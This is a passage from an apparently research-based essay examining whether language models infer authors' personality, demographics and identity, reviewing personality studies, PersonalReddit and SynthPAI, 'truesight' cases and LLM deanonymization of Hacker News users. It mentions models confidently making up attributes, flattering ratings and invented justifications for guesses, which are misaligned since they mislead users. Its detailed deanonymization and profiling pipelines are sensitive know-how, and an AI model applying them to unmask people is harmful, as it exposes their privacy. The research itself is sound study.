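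GPT-3.5's ratings correlated with the users' own questionnaire scores at 0.27 on average, and GPT-4's at 0.31. Park and colleagues' supervised, word-based model reached 0.41 for users who had answered all 100 questions, as all of Peters and Matz's users had. Peters and Matz compare their results with a figure of 0.37 for that model and call them slightly lower. Using the 0.41 figure, the word-based model accounts for about 17% of the variation in the scores, and GPT-4's ratings account for about 10%. The two groups of users were different, so the exact gap is uncertain.

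For 68 of the users, a Facebook friend had also filled in a short questionnaire. The friends' answers correlated with the users' own at 0.30 on average, and Peters and Matz conclude that the models are "on par" with human observers. With only 68 people, the true correlation could easily be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.50. As in the earlier Facebook studies, the friends were also judging someone they knew, rather than reading the posts the models read.

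Peters and Matz write that ChatGPT turns accounts of daily life into "a holistic picture" of someone's dispositions, but their method didn't allow for that, because the models never saw a user's 200 updates together. The researchers averaged separate ratings of ten batches to get each final score, which amounts to adding the batches up, whatever the models did within each one. Peters and Matz also say that how the models get from text to rating is unknown, and that they can't tell whether the models use the same cues as people.

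The analysis of gender rules out the crudest kind of stereotyping, but the ratings of men and women were still clearly distorted. GPT-4 rated women as more agreeable than men by about 0.9 standard deviations, while the difference in users' own answers was only about 0.15. The largest difference in the users' answers was in neuroticism, at about 0.4 standard deviations, but the models' ratings showed no significant difference there.

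When Peters and Matz adjusted the models' ratings for gender, the correlations with the questionnaire hardly changed. Adjusting for age made little difference either. If the models had only guessed each user's gender and applied a stereotype, their ratings couldn't have shown which women were more agreeable than other women. The models must have used something beyond the user's apparent age or gender, though it may have been the same swear words and party plans that a word counter uses.

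Language models also did worse than the best supervised systems in other tests. *Is ChatGPT a Good Personality Recognizer?* (2023) reports that ChatGPT, given no examples, did better than a simple recurrent neural network on the standard collection of student essays. It was 29% less accurate, in relative terms, than the best supervised system.

*Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4, on student essays, Facebook posts and Reddit comments. No combination of model and prompt was consistently reliable at classifying writers as high or low on a personality trait. Adding psychological and linguistic hints to the prompt reduced the number of unusable answers but also made the models more likely to label a trait as present. Extraversion was among the hardest traits to detect in this study, but among the easiest in Peters and Matz's.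 These results depend too much on the set-up to support a general claim that language models are good at detecting one trait and bad at another.

### Czech letters and the appeal of a safe answer

Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2023), in *Can ChatGPT read who you are?*, found almost no relation between ChatGPT's ratings of writers' Big Five personality traits and the writers' ratings of themselves. They had 155 Czechs each write four letters of 180 to 200 words: a job application, an invitation to join a friend on holiday, a complaint about problems at home and an apology. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, rated each letter separately for each trait, as did two human raters who had learned about the Big Five. The writers rated themselves on a questionnaire, and someone close to each writer also filled it in about them.

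The table gives the correlations with the authors' own scores, next to GPT-4's results on Facebook posts. The ChatGPT column shows the best of four prompts.

| Trait | GPT-4, Facebook posts | ChatGPT, Czech letters | Human rater A, same letters | Human rater B, same letters | Person close to the author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
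| Extraversion | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Agreeableness | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Neuroticism | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.42 |

ChatGPT's correlation averaged 0.07, and the human raters' were 0.07 and 0.04. The model matched the human raters because neither could infer much from the letters. "As good as people" can therefore mean a correlation of 0.30 on Facebook posts or 0.07 on Czech letters, depending on how much people could infer from the text.

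Derner and colleagues still describe ChatGPT's performance as competitive, partly because its ratings were usually closer to the letter writers' own scores than the human raters' were. But a rater can get close to those scores by giving everyone a safe answer. With the prompt used in the table, ChatGPT rated agreeableness high in 91% of the letters by people who rated themselves as agreeable, but low in only 10% of the letters by people who rated themselves as disagreeable.

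The published averages and spreads let us calculate how accurate guesses would have been without reading the letters. Giving every author a 3 out of 4 for agreeableness would have given a root-mean-square error of 0.87 points. ChatGPT's best result was 0.94, and people who knew the authors had an error of 1.03. Giving everyone the rounded average would also have beaten ChatGPT on the other four traits, though only barely on openness. Derner and colleagues didn't test a word-count classifier on these letters, so we don't know how one would have compared, and it might have done no better.

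The letters were much shorter than 200 status updates, which may partly explain why ChatGPT reached only 0.07 on them while GPT-4 reached 0.31 on Facebook. Length can't be the whole explanation, because Peters and Matz's models already did fairly well with 20 updates, or about 340 words.

The kind of text probably mattered more. Facebook users reveal something about themselves by choosing what to post about, whereas people assigned to write an apology all have to sound sorry. Some kinds of letter seemed to reveal particular traits. ChatGPT's ratings of conscientiousness correlated with the writers' scores at 0.25 to 0.33 for the holiday letters, and its ratings of agreeableness at 0.21 to 0.28 for the complaints. However, there were 80 combinations of trait, letter and prompt, so a few promising results would have appeared by chance.

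The correlations also depended on how Derner and colleagues worded and ordered the prompt. For conscientiousness, the correlation over all the letters ranged from 0.02 to 0.16. They had also converted the questionnaire scores to coarse scales with three or five steps, which weakens correlations. But people who knew the letter writers achieved an average correlation of 0.41 on the same scales, so the scales can't have been the main obstacle. ChatGPT's command of Czech can't have been the main obstacle either, unless the two human raters also struggled with the language.

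### Gender, age and other demographic facts

*Language Models Model Us* tested how well GPT-3.5 could infer five attributes of people from their profiles on the dating site OKCupid, and its accuracy varied greatly between attributes. Most runs used 300 profiles, so the 86% accuracy for gender has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

| Attribute | Share of the largest group | GPT-3.5's accuracy | Brier score of the population shares | Brier score of GPT-3.5 |
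|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | 86% | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Education | 56% | 79% | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Ethnicity | 60% | 82% | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Age (30 and under, or over 30) | 53% | 66% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Sexual orientation | 93% | 67% | 0.29 | 0.42 |

The Brier score measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth, and here it runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. GPT-3.5 guessed age with 66% accuracy, a κ of only about 0.3. This was more accurate than giving the same answer every time, but its Brier score was slightly worse than if it had always used each age group's share as the probability, because it gave its wrong guesses too high a probability.

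GPT-3.5 was 67% accurate on sexual orientation, much worse than calling everyone straight. The two baseline figures for this attribute are inconsistent, because one puts the share of straight writers at 93%, while the other, a Brier score of 0.29, implies about 83%. GPT-3.5's accuracy is well below both.

When the researchers removed profiles containing words that gave away the writer's gender, accuracy on gender fell only from 90% to 88%. A brief trial of a newer GPT-4 model showed no clear improvement. But they didn't train a word-count classifier on other OKCupid profiles, which would have been the natural comparison. The experiment shows that GPT-3.5 had learned a good deal about how men and women describe themselves, but not whether such a classifier would have done as well.

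Song lyrics were harder to classify. In *Probing Cultural Signals in Large Language Models through Author Profiling*, Lafargue, Guerra-Adames and colleagues (2026) gave several open models the lyrics of more than 10,000 songs by solo artists and asked for the singer's gender and ethnicity, defined as one of six world regions. They first translated all non-English lyrics into English so that grammatical gender wouldn't reveal the singer's gender.

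The best model, Mistral's 24-billion-parameter Small 3.2, correctly identified the singer's gender for 76% of songs and region for 44%. The test sets had equal numbers from each group, so these figures correspond to κ values of 0.52 and 0.33. The singers may not have written their own songs, which limits how accurate any system could be.

Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, tested a mixture of the two approaches on over a million Reddit comments. They used a small neural network to turn each comment into an embedding, then trained logistic regressions and decision trees to predict attributes from the embeddings. The logistic regression adds up weighted numbers as a word-count classifier does, but those numbers come from a network that takes word order into account. Maharjan, Jin and colleagues also study embeddings for predicting attributes, in *Psychometric Evaluation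 of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction*.

Agarwalla and Sayer report gains in macro-F1 over always giving the same answer of 0.25 for gender, 0.25 for living in the United States, 0.24 for being under 25, and 0.20 to 0.23 for four Myers-Briggs personality types. These gains are modest. With two equal groups, a coin toss would gain 0.17, and a gain of 0.25 means a macro-F1 of about 0.59.

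They also used an early search to pick the most promising combinations of forum and attribute, and some comments stated the answer outright ("I'm a single male"). The authors suggest that larger language models may be better at such guesses, but they didn't ask one to guess. The study belongs with the supervised baselines, and its modest scores show that a single comment reveals little.

### Answers the model may have seen before

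A language model's training data may include the test texts, a problem known as contamination. The texts alone wouldn't give the model the answers, but public datasets often list each text next to its author's attributes. A model that had memorised those records could recall the answer instead of inferring it.

GPT-3.5 may have seen the OKCupid profiles in training, since they dated from 2012, so the researchers repeated the gender test on student essays from the Persuade 2.0 collection, which was too recent for the model to have seen. Accuracy fell from 90% to 80%. Memory could explain some of this drop, but the difference in subject matter could explain all of it, because the students were writing on set topics while the OKCupid users were describing themselves.

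The other OKCupid results are better evidence against memorisation. A model that had memorised the records would have predicted the writers' ages and sexual orientations as well as their gender, but GPT-3.5 predicted both poorly. The low personality scores also count against memorisation, because the scores from a model that had memorised people's questionnaire results should have correlated with those results at far more than 0.3.

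Lyrics are a harder case because they appear all over the internet next to the singer's name. Lafargue and colleagues mostly used models with 7 to 24 billion parameters, since larger models memorise more. They also checked some answers and found that the models didn't recognise songs by performers as famous as Eminem. This makes direct recall less likely. A model might still have memorised a loose association between certain kinds of lines and certain kinds of singers, which is hard to separate from inference.

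### Base rates, flattering guesses and refusals

A supervised classifier learns how common each group is from its labelled texts, while a language model given no examples has to rely on its own assumptions about this. Suppose that a phrase is three times as common among gay and bisexual writers as among straight ones, and that 7% of a site's users are gay or bisexual. A user who writes the phrase then has an 18% chance of being gay or bisexual. A model that weighed the phrase correctly but started from even odds would put the chance at 75%.

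Something like this may have happened with the OKCupid profiles, though the experiment can't show it. Most of Lafargue and colleagues' models were biased towards North America, even though the songs came equally from six regions. Such a bias can lower accuracy even if a model has picked up the cues in the text. It can also raise accuracy if the sample happens to match the model's assumptions. Comparing scores within each group, as well as overall, helps to expose both effects.

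Flattery is a related problem. Derner and colleagues found that ChatGPT tended to describe people as outgoing, agreeable, conscientious, stable and open, and suggested that training on human feedback may favour such answers. But Peters and Matz's models rated users as less agreeable, less conscientious and more neurotic than the users rated themselves.

Adding the same amount to everyone's score doesn't change a correlation, so flattery alone would not lower r. It lowers r when the model gives almost everyone the same high score, because the scores then barely distinguish one person from another. ChatGPT's extraversion ratings for the Czech letters varied only about half as much as the letter writers' own scores.

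Safety training can also hide what a model has learned. Agarwalla and Sayer note that chatbots asked to guess a user's age may evade the question, refuse, or respond that they can't. If researchers count refusals as errors or replace them with the most common label, the model's score may understate what it has learned. Refusals don't explain the poor results in the Czech study, where fewer than one answer in a thousand was unusable. But for newer models that refuse more often, a low score would be weak evidence that the model hasn't inferred the trait.

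### One model for many attributes

A trained word counter often beats a language model on a single attribute, but one trained to predict gender can't predict education. GPT-3.5 guessed gender, education and ethnicity with no training for any of these tasks, and Staab and colleagues' tests on Reddit added location, income and other attributes. Defenders of the view that language models model authors can argue that a system able to guess almost any attribute might seem to need a general picture of the author.

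Language models have an advantage over the older classifiers because they can guess at facts about a writer that nobody has collected labels for, such as whether the writer owns a dog or has ever lived abroad.

Yet a language model could infer many attributes without modeling any particular author. Schwartz and colleagues used 24,530 words and phrases. A table with a weight for each of them on a hundred attributes would hold about 2.5 million numbers, and GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. A model could easily store a hundred word-count classifiers and use the right one for each question. Nobody has shown that language models work this way, but because they could, breadth is likely under either explanation and is little evidence for one over the other.

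Some of the breadth also comes from the text, because people's writing contains cues to many things about them and any sufficiently general method will find some of each. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on word frequencies or embeddings to predict age group, gender, political affiliation, personality, empathy and moral values. Predictions of all six were better than a random baseline, with average F1 scores of 0.69 against 0.50 for gender and 0.66 against 0.51 for personality. In *Systematic Evaluation of Auto-Encoding and Large Language Model Representations*, Singh, Varadarajan and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of an even wider range of characteristics, from passing moods to substance use.

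The argument would be stronger if the model's guesses about different attributes were consistent with one another. *From Five Dimensions to Many* tested something close to this, though with questionnaires instead of texts. The researchers gave language models the Big Five answers of 816 people and asked the models to fill in nine other psychological scales as each person would. The correlations between scales in the models' answers closely matched those in the real answers (R² above 0.89), much more closely than a prediction based on how similar the scales were in meaning.

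So the models had learned how traits tend to go together in people, beyond what the wording of the scales reveals. A set of separate word counters wouldn't capture this. But the 0.89 describes a pattern across the whole group, and a model could reproduce it from general associations, such as anxious people usually being lonely too, without being right about any one of the 816 individuals. The models also received the personality scores as input, so an experiment on author modelling would have to start from a person's writing instead. It would then test whether new evidence about one attribute, such as the writer's job, also changes the model's guesses about the others in the right direction.

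## Inferences that word counts cannot make

One way to distinguish language models from word-count classifiers is to test the models on questions that such a classifier must get wrong because of how it works.

### The same words in a different order

Here are two sentences that someone might write online:

> My daughter is older than my boss.

> My boss is older than my daughter.

The writer of the first sentence is probably middle-aged or older. Bosses are nearly always adults, so the daughter must be one too, and parents are usually at least twenty years older than their children. If the boss is 30, the writer is probably over 50. The second sentence reveals much less about age, because almost any employee with a daughter at school could have written it.

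Like the earlier pair about a doctor and a son, these sentences contain exactly the same words, so a word-count classifier must give them the same score. More training data can't change this, and neither can a more complex formula that still uses only the counts, such as one that gives "daughter" more weight when "boss" also occurs. If a test consisted of such pairs, each with one sentence by an older person and one by a younger person, the classifier would be right exactly half the time.

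Burger and colleagues also counted pairs of adjacent words, but that barely helps here because the two sentences share five of their six word pairs, differing only in "daughter is" and "boss is". A classifier might learn that people who write "daughter is" tend to be older and so get this example right by luck. It would get the example wrong if both sentences said "younger" instead of "older".

A classifier that counts four-word phrases can use "older than my boss" as a good cue to the writer's age. But the writer could instead say that her daughter is older, believe it or not, than the man who signs her timesheets. The classifier needs a separate weight for every such wording, and each one has to appear often enough in the training data for the classifier to learn its weight.

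A language model that handled many varied pairs correctly would therefore be doing more than adding up words and short phrases. It receives the words in order, but only experiments that shuffle its input can show how much it depends on that order. To answer correctly, it has to keep track of who is older than whom and use one fact about parents and one about bosses, but it doesn't need any information about what the writer thinks or feels.

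### From a hook turn to Melbourne

The comment about the hook turn, which Staab and colleagues use as their main example, seems to require knowledge from outside the text. A reader could get from the comment to the city in three steps:

1. The writer always gets stuck at this intersection on "my commute", so they regularly travel through a place where drivers make hook turns.
2. A hook turn is a right turn from the left-hand lane, and it is particularly common in Melbourne.
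3. People usually live within reach of their work, so the writer probably lives in or near Melbourne.

The first step depends on how the words relate to each other. A tourist who wrote that hook turns made him glad he had no commute would be using the same telling words without living in Melbourne. The second step relies on a fact that the comment doesn't mention, and GPT-4 gave that fact as its reason.

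A classifier that counted word pairs could also learn "hook turn" as a cue to Melbourne, but only from labelled authors who had used the phrase, and finding enough of them might take a very large dataset. As an invented example, suppose that one labelled author in 500 lives in Melbourne and that one Melbourne author in 1,000 mentions hook turns. The dataset would then need about five million labelled authors to include ten from Melbourne who used the phrase. By comparison, RedDust, a collection described in *SPARC* (2026), labels more than 300,000 Reddit users, and its labels cover profession, hobby, family status, age and gender but not location.

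GPT-4 may not have gone through the three steps. It could have learned a direct association between "hook turn" and Melbourne, used that to answer, and then produced a sensible explanation. A word counter trained on a realistic number of labels couldn't make this inference, but the example doesn't prove that GPT-4 reasoned its way to the answer.

### The PersonalReddit test

The full study used 520 randomly sampled Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. Staab and colleagues kept only comments from 381 forums where people were likely to reveal personal details. To protect privacy, they labelled the profiles themselves, which took about 112 hours. They looked for eight attributes and gave each label two ratings from 1 to 5, one for how certain they were and one for how hard it was to infer.

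They published synthetic examples of each difficulty level, because the real comments were private:

- At level 1, the writer mentions having a master's degree.
- At level 2, the writer remembers watching the 1969 moon landing at the age of six, so working out their age takes one subtraction.
- At level 3, the writer has the same memory from first grade, so the reader must also know how old first-graders are.
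- At level 4, a Swiss student had to do "RS" before university. This is military recruit school, which is compulsory only for men.
- At level 5, a teacher started work earlier than colleagues who have a "Magister" but now earns less than they do, because salaries follow a fixed table. The teacher therefore has only a bachelor's degree.

The last example is especially hard to get right by counting words, because "magister" would normally suggest that the writer has a master's degree, but here the colleagues have the degree.

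For 51 labels, the labellers could infer the answer only from the forum name, which the models didn't see. GPT-4 got many of these right from the comments alone, so the comments in some profiles contained evidence that the labellers had missed or couldn't use.

Staab and colleagues tested nine models on the 1,066 labels they were reasonably certain of. Each model read a profile's comments and gave three ranked guesses for each attribute. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. The smallest version of Llama 2, an open model, was right on its first guess 51% of the time, and the largest version was right 66% of the time.

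| Attribute | Labels tested | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% |
| Age (within five years) | 120 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% |

Sex was the easiest attribute to infer and accounted for over a quarter of the labels. Without it, overall accuracy falls to about 81%. The result for location is more impressive than a comparison with sex suggests, because the model had to name a place without a list to choose from.

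When two of the labellers labelled the same profiles, they agreed on 222 of 246 attributes, or 90%. GPT-4's first guess matched 92.7% of those 222 labels, so some of its apparent errors elsewhere may have been the labellers' errors.

The test also scored only about a quarter of the 4,160 possible answers (eight attributes for each of 520 people), because the rest had no label that counted. It therefore didn't measure how often GPT-4 would confidently make up an answer when the comments contained no evidence. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) studies this behavior, which it calls over-inference, in 12 newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

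### Easy and hard profiles

About three quarters of the labels had a difficulty of 1 or 2, meaning that the comments stated the answer or made it fairly obvious. The overall score therefore mostly measures how well GPT-4 picks up plain hints. Many of these hints would also help a model that only counts words. For example, a writer who mentions "my husband" is usually a woman, and the word "husband" alone makes that likely.

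Staab and colleagues also ran the comments through a commercial anonymisation tool, which replaced names, places, organisations, dates, ages and numbers with asterisks. They then tested GPT-4 again on location, age, occupation, place of birth and income.

| Difficulty | Labels | Correct on original comments | Correct after anonymisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 187 | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 174 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
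| 3 | 95 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 38 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 | 13 | 69.2% | 61.5% |

GPT-4 did better at level 4 than at level 3 on the original comments. Staab and colleagues explain that level 4 often required people to look up facts with a search engine, such as where a local drink comes from, but did not require much reasoning. GPT-4 already knows many such facts. So people often found these profiles hard because they lacked general knowledge, not because they lacked insight into the writer.

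The tool lowered accuracy most at level 1, where it could delete the answer itself. It also lowered accuracy a lot at level 4, perhaps because it removed the names of local events. It seems to have had very little effect at level 5, where the number of correct answers fell from nine to eight out of 13, but that sample is far too small to support a conclusion. GPT-4 still located about 55% of people after the tool had removed the places they mentioned, compared with 86% before, so it must have used other clues, such as regional slang.

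Memorisation probably doesn't explain the results. Staab and colleagues gave the models the beginnings of 720 of the longer comments and compared their continuations with the real ones. The only close matches were text that appears in many places online, mostly addresses of well-known websites. GPT-4 passed this check, but they couldn't run it on the Claude models.

### The missing word-count baseline

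Staab and colleagues didn't compare the models with a word-count classifier on the Reddit profiles. They could hardly have trained a good one on 520 people, only 41 of whom had a usable label for place of birth. A classifier trained on the RedDust users would have been a fairer comparison, at least for age and sex. Without such a comparison, we can't tell how many of GPT-4's 912 correct answers needed more than word counts.

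Staab and colleagues roughly compared GPT-4 with entries in the 2018 PAN contest, where programs guessed the gender of Twitter users from 100 tweets each. GPT-4 had no labelled examples and was right for 1,715 of 1,900 English-speaking users, or 90%. The best text-only entry, trained on 3,000 labelled users, had reached 82.2%. Staab and colleagues couldn't get the contest's test set, so they took their 1,900 users from its training data.

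The gap of eight percentage points is too large to be due to chance in the choice of users. The result suggests that GPT-4 was better at this task than systems trained on 3,000 people. But Burger and colleagues trained their Twitter classifier on nearly fifty times as many people, and it was still improving when they ran out of data. Staab and colleagues also don't report checking whether GPT-4 had seen the contest's tweets during training.

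In another comparison, GPT-4 read census records instead of people's writing. The records covered 1,000 New York residents born outside the United States, and GPT-4 had to guess a missing entry, such as a person's country of birth from their neighbourhood, income and citizenship. For place of birth, income and sex, it was almost as accurate as a decision-tree method trained on about 100,000 records. GPT-4 had evidently learned how people's circumstances tend to go together. This is knowledge about populations, though it would help GPT-4 guess an individual author's income once it had worked out their job and city.

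### Test authors who don't exist

Staab and colleagues couldn't publish their Reddit data because it would have exposed real people. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced SynthPAI, a dataset of 7,823 comments by 300 imaginary forum users. GPT-4 wrote a profile for each user with the same eight attributes and a description of how such a person might write. Language models then played these users in 103 discussion threads, with instructions to write comments that strongly reflected the profile without stating any of the attributes.

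GPT-4 labelled what a reader could infer from the comments, and people checked and corrected the labels. Yukhymenko and colleagues then combined the labels for each user and kept the 1,110 that matched the original profiles. People asked to tell the comments from real ones did barely better than chance. The researchers also repeated the main Reddit experiments with 18 models and reached the same conclusions.

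SynthPAI has a more reliable answer key than PersonalReddit because each profile existed before anyone read the comments. But the dataset leaves out cases in which the comments misled the people checking them. If a 60-year-old character sounded 30 and the checker labelled them 30, the label didn't match the profile and was dropped. This makes the test easier than guessing about real strangers, whose writing is often misleading.

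The more serious problem for our question is that a language model wrote the comments. A comment by an imaginary 45-year-old nurse reflects what the model associates with 45-year-old nurses. Another model may guess her job correctly because it learned the same stereotypes from similar training data. The nurse has no beliefs or feelings for that model to represent, so SynthPAI can be used to test privacy tools but provides little evidence about whether models understand real authors.

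*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) tested what an attacker could learn about the 300 SynthPAI authors without seeing their comments. The attacker had a sample of under 0.2% of the numbers that a Qwen model holds in memory as it reads them. A predictor trained on other authors missed a new author's age by 6.6 years on average, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median.

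*Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) reports that six models were far more accurate than people at inferring attributes from synthetic profiles with text and images. This result calls for caution because Qwen and GPT-4o, which judged whether the guesses were right, were also among the systems tested. A judge that shares a tested model's assumptions may accept answers that a person would reject.

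### Knowing the facts and working out the rest

The harder Reddit examples are a problem for the simplest version of the cue-aggregation account. Adding up single-word weights can't show that the "Magister" belongs to the teacher's colleagues, or who is older in the sentence about the boss. If language models reliably get such cases right, they are combining words in ways that a word-count classifier can't.

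But none of these examples requires a model of the author's mind. An encyclopedia supplies the facts about hook turns and Swiss recruit school. Subtraction gives the age of someone who was six in 1969. For the teacher, a reader has to know that teachers with a higher degree earn more under the salary table. The conclusions are about where people live, how old they are and what qualifications they have, and a reader could reach them without considering what the person was like.

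We could even write the hook-turn inference as a rule for an old-fashioned logic program: if a person commutes through a place in a city, that person probably lives in or near the city. The program would store the author as a label with facts attached. Defenders of the author-modelling reading could fairly call this a structured model of the author, because it connects several facts about the same person. But the model is very thin, since it includes none of the author's beliefs, aims or feelings.

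Scores on PersonalReddit are limited in what they could show because all eight attributes are circumstances that might appear on an official form. A model could get all 1,066 labels right and still be unable to tell whether the writer of the night-shift comment really loves her job.

Experimenters could also use invented facts to test whether models work out their answers or mostly retrieve associations. A prompt might explain that drivers in the imaginary town of Orrin must flash their lights before crossing a bridge, then include a comment in which a driver complains about forgetting to flash at the bridge on the way to work. No training text connects this custom with Orrin, so a model would have to combine the rule with the comment to name the town. Success would be good evidence of deduction, but the deduction would again be about the writer's circumstances.

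### Truesight

Language models can sometimes name the person who wrote a text, which seems more uncanny than guessing the author's age. Users of LessWrong, a forum that often discusses AI, call this "truesight", a term they also use more broadly for a model's ability to infer a surprising amount about whoever produced the text in its prompt.

In one of the best-known cases, a researcher known as Janus showed that the GPT-4 base model, the version before OpenAI trained it to act as a chatbot, could identify Gwern Branwen from a 300-word comment with 92% confidence. Branwen has published a great deal online under the name Gwern. He repeated the test with his own new comments and found that the public chatbot could identify him too. It also recognised a recent comment by the blogger Scott Alexander, but attributed that comment to a username that didn't exist. Branwen concluded that the model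 might not have found the answer by the reasoning it gave.

Some users have reported that models can also guess beliefs. One user gave the GPT-4 base model a personal essay and asked for several continuations, one of which was an imaginary second post listing ideas that the writer endorsed. According to the user, the list included unusual beliefs that they held and thought the essay had not revealed. It also included beliefs they didn't hold, and the model missed their main interest at the time. A claim about minds needs this sort of evidence, but nobody counted the hits and misses or checked how many the model would have got right for a different essay by a similar person.

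Truesight became much better known in April 2026, when the journalist Kelsey Piper described her tests of Claude Opus 4.7 in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument. Claude named her from 125 words of an unpublished column, while ChatGPT guessed Matt Yglesias and Gemini guessed Scott Alexander. Claude also identified her from a school progress report, a film review and a college application essay from 15 years earlier, and it needed about 500 words to identify her from a fantasy novel. The column gave the same result when Piper tested it without her account and when a friend tested it on his own computer.

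Others have tested whether Claude could identify them from their writing. The columnist Megan McArdle, quoted in FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026), found that Claude needed 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026) reports that Claude could name him, although he considers himself one of the most minor people to have written anything online. His sample mentioned Brazilian jiu-jitsu, which he had hardly ever written about in public. Claude couldn't identify him from the introduction to his prompt alone, so the sample must have contributed something.

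### Style, subject and reputation

These striking cases are a poor argument against cue counting, because attributing texts by word frequency is one of its oldest successes, dating back to the statistical work on the *Federalist* papers. Branwen himself files reports of truesight under stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, in his *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* (2023).

Weak cues could together pick out one writer among thousands. Suppose that 10,000 people are equally likely to have written a passage, and that it contains 14 independent cues, each twice as common in one person's writing as in everyone else's. Together, the cues make that person 2^14, or 16,384, times as likely as any other candidate to be the author. The probability that this person wrote the passage rises from 0.01% to about 62%. A 125-word passage could easily contain 14 such cues, including its subject,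 its punctuation and a favourite adverb.

In practice, people who write alike share many cues, so we should expect a system that adds up cues to confuse an author with similar writers. Piper found such mistakes. Claude couldn't identify friends of hers who had published little, but it sometimes guessed other members of the same circle. For a friend's messages in a private chat group, it guessed Piper and another member of the group. If Claude had seen little by the true author, the closest match it knew would often be someone with the same habits of style.

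The subject of a text can also reveal its author. In *Ask an LLM*, Carrigan gave Claude Opus 4.5 a page of an unpublished academic draft, and the first clues Claude listed were a citation of the sociologist Margaret Archer and the use of her terminology. One reader who commented on *Claude knows who you are* had four successes and four failures, and thought the successes came more from subject matter than style. But subject matter can't explain everything, since Piper had never published film reviews and Claude still recognised hers.

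The test itself may supply a cue. One of Piper's readers suggested that she is known for asking models to guess authors, so the request already makes her a more likely answer. Another reader kept getting the wrong names until he deleted a list of his favourite writers from his account settings. After that, Claude consistently named Piper.

Piper also noticed that Claude's explanations were often nonsense. One, for example, was that a film she had reviewed was famously popular with effective altruists, which she doubted. She suspects that models detect tiny habits in the prose and then make up the reasoning behind their guesses. If she is right, truesight is closer to word counting than those explanations suggest.

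The ability varies between model versions. In his follow-up, *Claude doesn't know who you are*, Stevens reports that Claude Opus 4.8 refused such requests much more often and never identified him when it did guess. Another writer found that Opus 4.8 recognised one of his forthcoming posts but missed a text that Opus 4.7 had identified. Readers disagreed about whether Anthropic had trained the model to withhold its guesses or the model had become worse at making them.

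### Controlled tests of identification

Most of these reports come from people who tested their own writing, and people are more likely to post about a surprising success than a failure. Results from controlled tests are less impressive. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) tested whether open models could choose the author of a text from a set of candidates. The models did badly when given only the candidates' names, but improved when also given writing samples or descriptions of each candidate's style. The best method compared numerical representations of style instead of asking a language model for the answer. The study concludes that open models can't yet attribute authorship reliably.

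To recognise a writer, a model needs examples of that person's work, either in the prompt or in its training data. It can infer attributes without such examples, for instance by guessing that a stranger is a nurse. A model's ability to recognise famous writers is therefore poor evidence of how well it understands people it has never read.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied how well language models can identify people from the facts they reveal about themselves. They found 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, then removed names, links and other direct identifiers. A language model with web search correctly identified 226 users (67%) and named the wrong person for 25. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

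In a larger test, they tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. A language model first summarised what each user's posts revealed. The system then searched for similar summaries, and other models compared the best candidates in detail. The table shows how many people each method could find if it answered only when confident enough to be right 90% or 99% of the time.

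| Method | Found at 90% precision | Found at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a list of attributes, without a language model | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Searching for similar summaries | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Searching, then comparing candidates with a language model | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The first row adapts an older attack that linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. It compares people on 332 attributes such as cities, schools and programming languages, so it isn't a word-count baseline. The near-zero score shows that this method works badly on such profiles, but a stylometric classifier might have done much better. The people in the test had linked their accounts publicly, which probably made them easier to find than someone trying to hide.

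Lermen and colleagues write that a skilled investigator would recognise the same signals as the models, and that the main change is the cost. Their system replaced the original posts with summaries before it searched for matches, so it can't have relied much on how often people use words like "upon".

One of their simplified examples combines language understanding with cue aggregation. Two reviews of an imaginary film praise the same actor, the same rooftop scene and the neon lighting. The model attributes both to the same person because three specific details are unlikely to match by chance. If one reviewer in ten mentioned each detail independently, only one in a thousand would mention all three. To find the cues, the model had to recognise that "neon signs" and "neon lighting" mean the same thing, and that a reviewer who thought the actor was miscast disagrees with one who loved him.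 It then combined the cues much as a word-count classifier would.

Results from real film discussions are consistent with this. Lermen and colleagues split each Reddit user's posts about films into two sets, then tried to match the sets that came from the same user. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users whose sets had one film in common and 48.1% of those whose sets shared ten or more.

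## What language models represent about an author internally

A model's answers can show that it does more than count words, but they can't show whether it keeps and uses an estimate of the author. Researchers have looked for such an estimate inside models, mostly with probes.

### How a probe works

While a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts an attribute from them. To make one for gender, a researcher runs labelled texts through the model, saves the activations at one layer, and fits a logistic regression with this score:

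score = b + θ · h

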